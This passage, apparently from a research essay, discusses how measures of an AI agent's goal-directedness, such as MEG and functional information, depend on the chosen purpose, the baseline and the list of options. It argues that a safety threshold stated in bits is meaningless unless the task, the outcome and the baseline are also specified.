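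A measure becomes unreliable if people can choose the frame after seeing the results, or if equally reasonable frames reverse the conclusion. Changing the purpose can reverse a ranking, as the maze agent's scores for yellow things and lines show, but changing the baseline can't if we score both systems for the same purpose and against the same set of policies. Under any distribution over those policies, the share that matches or beats the better system can't be larger than the share that matches or beats the worse one, so a poor baseline can at worst produce a tie. This doesn't hold for the repair based on ability, which compares each system with a different set of policies, or for comparisons between different tasks.

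The number of bits still depends on the baseline. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* requires the distribution of performance over all possible configurations, which a system's selection history doesn't contain. The two-weight mouse network had 1, 2 or 2.76 bits for identical behaviour, depending on how a programmer set its starting weights. MEG fixes its baseline by making every option equally likely, but somebody still has to list the options. A perfect mouse has 1 bit if we record its moves as left or right, and 2 bits if we record four directions and only one leads to the cheese. Developers could therefore use either measure to check whether a new version of an agent pursues a named outcome more strongly than the old version did on the same task. But a safety rule that prohibited agents with more than 20 bits of goal-directedness would be meaningless unless it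 also specified the task, the outcome and the baseline.
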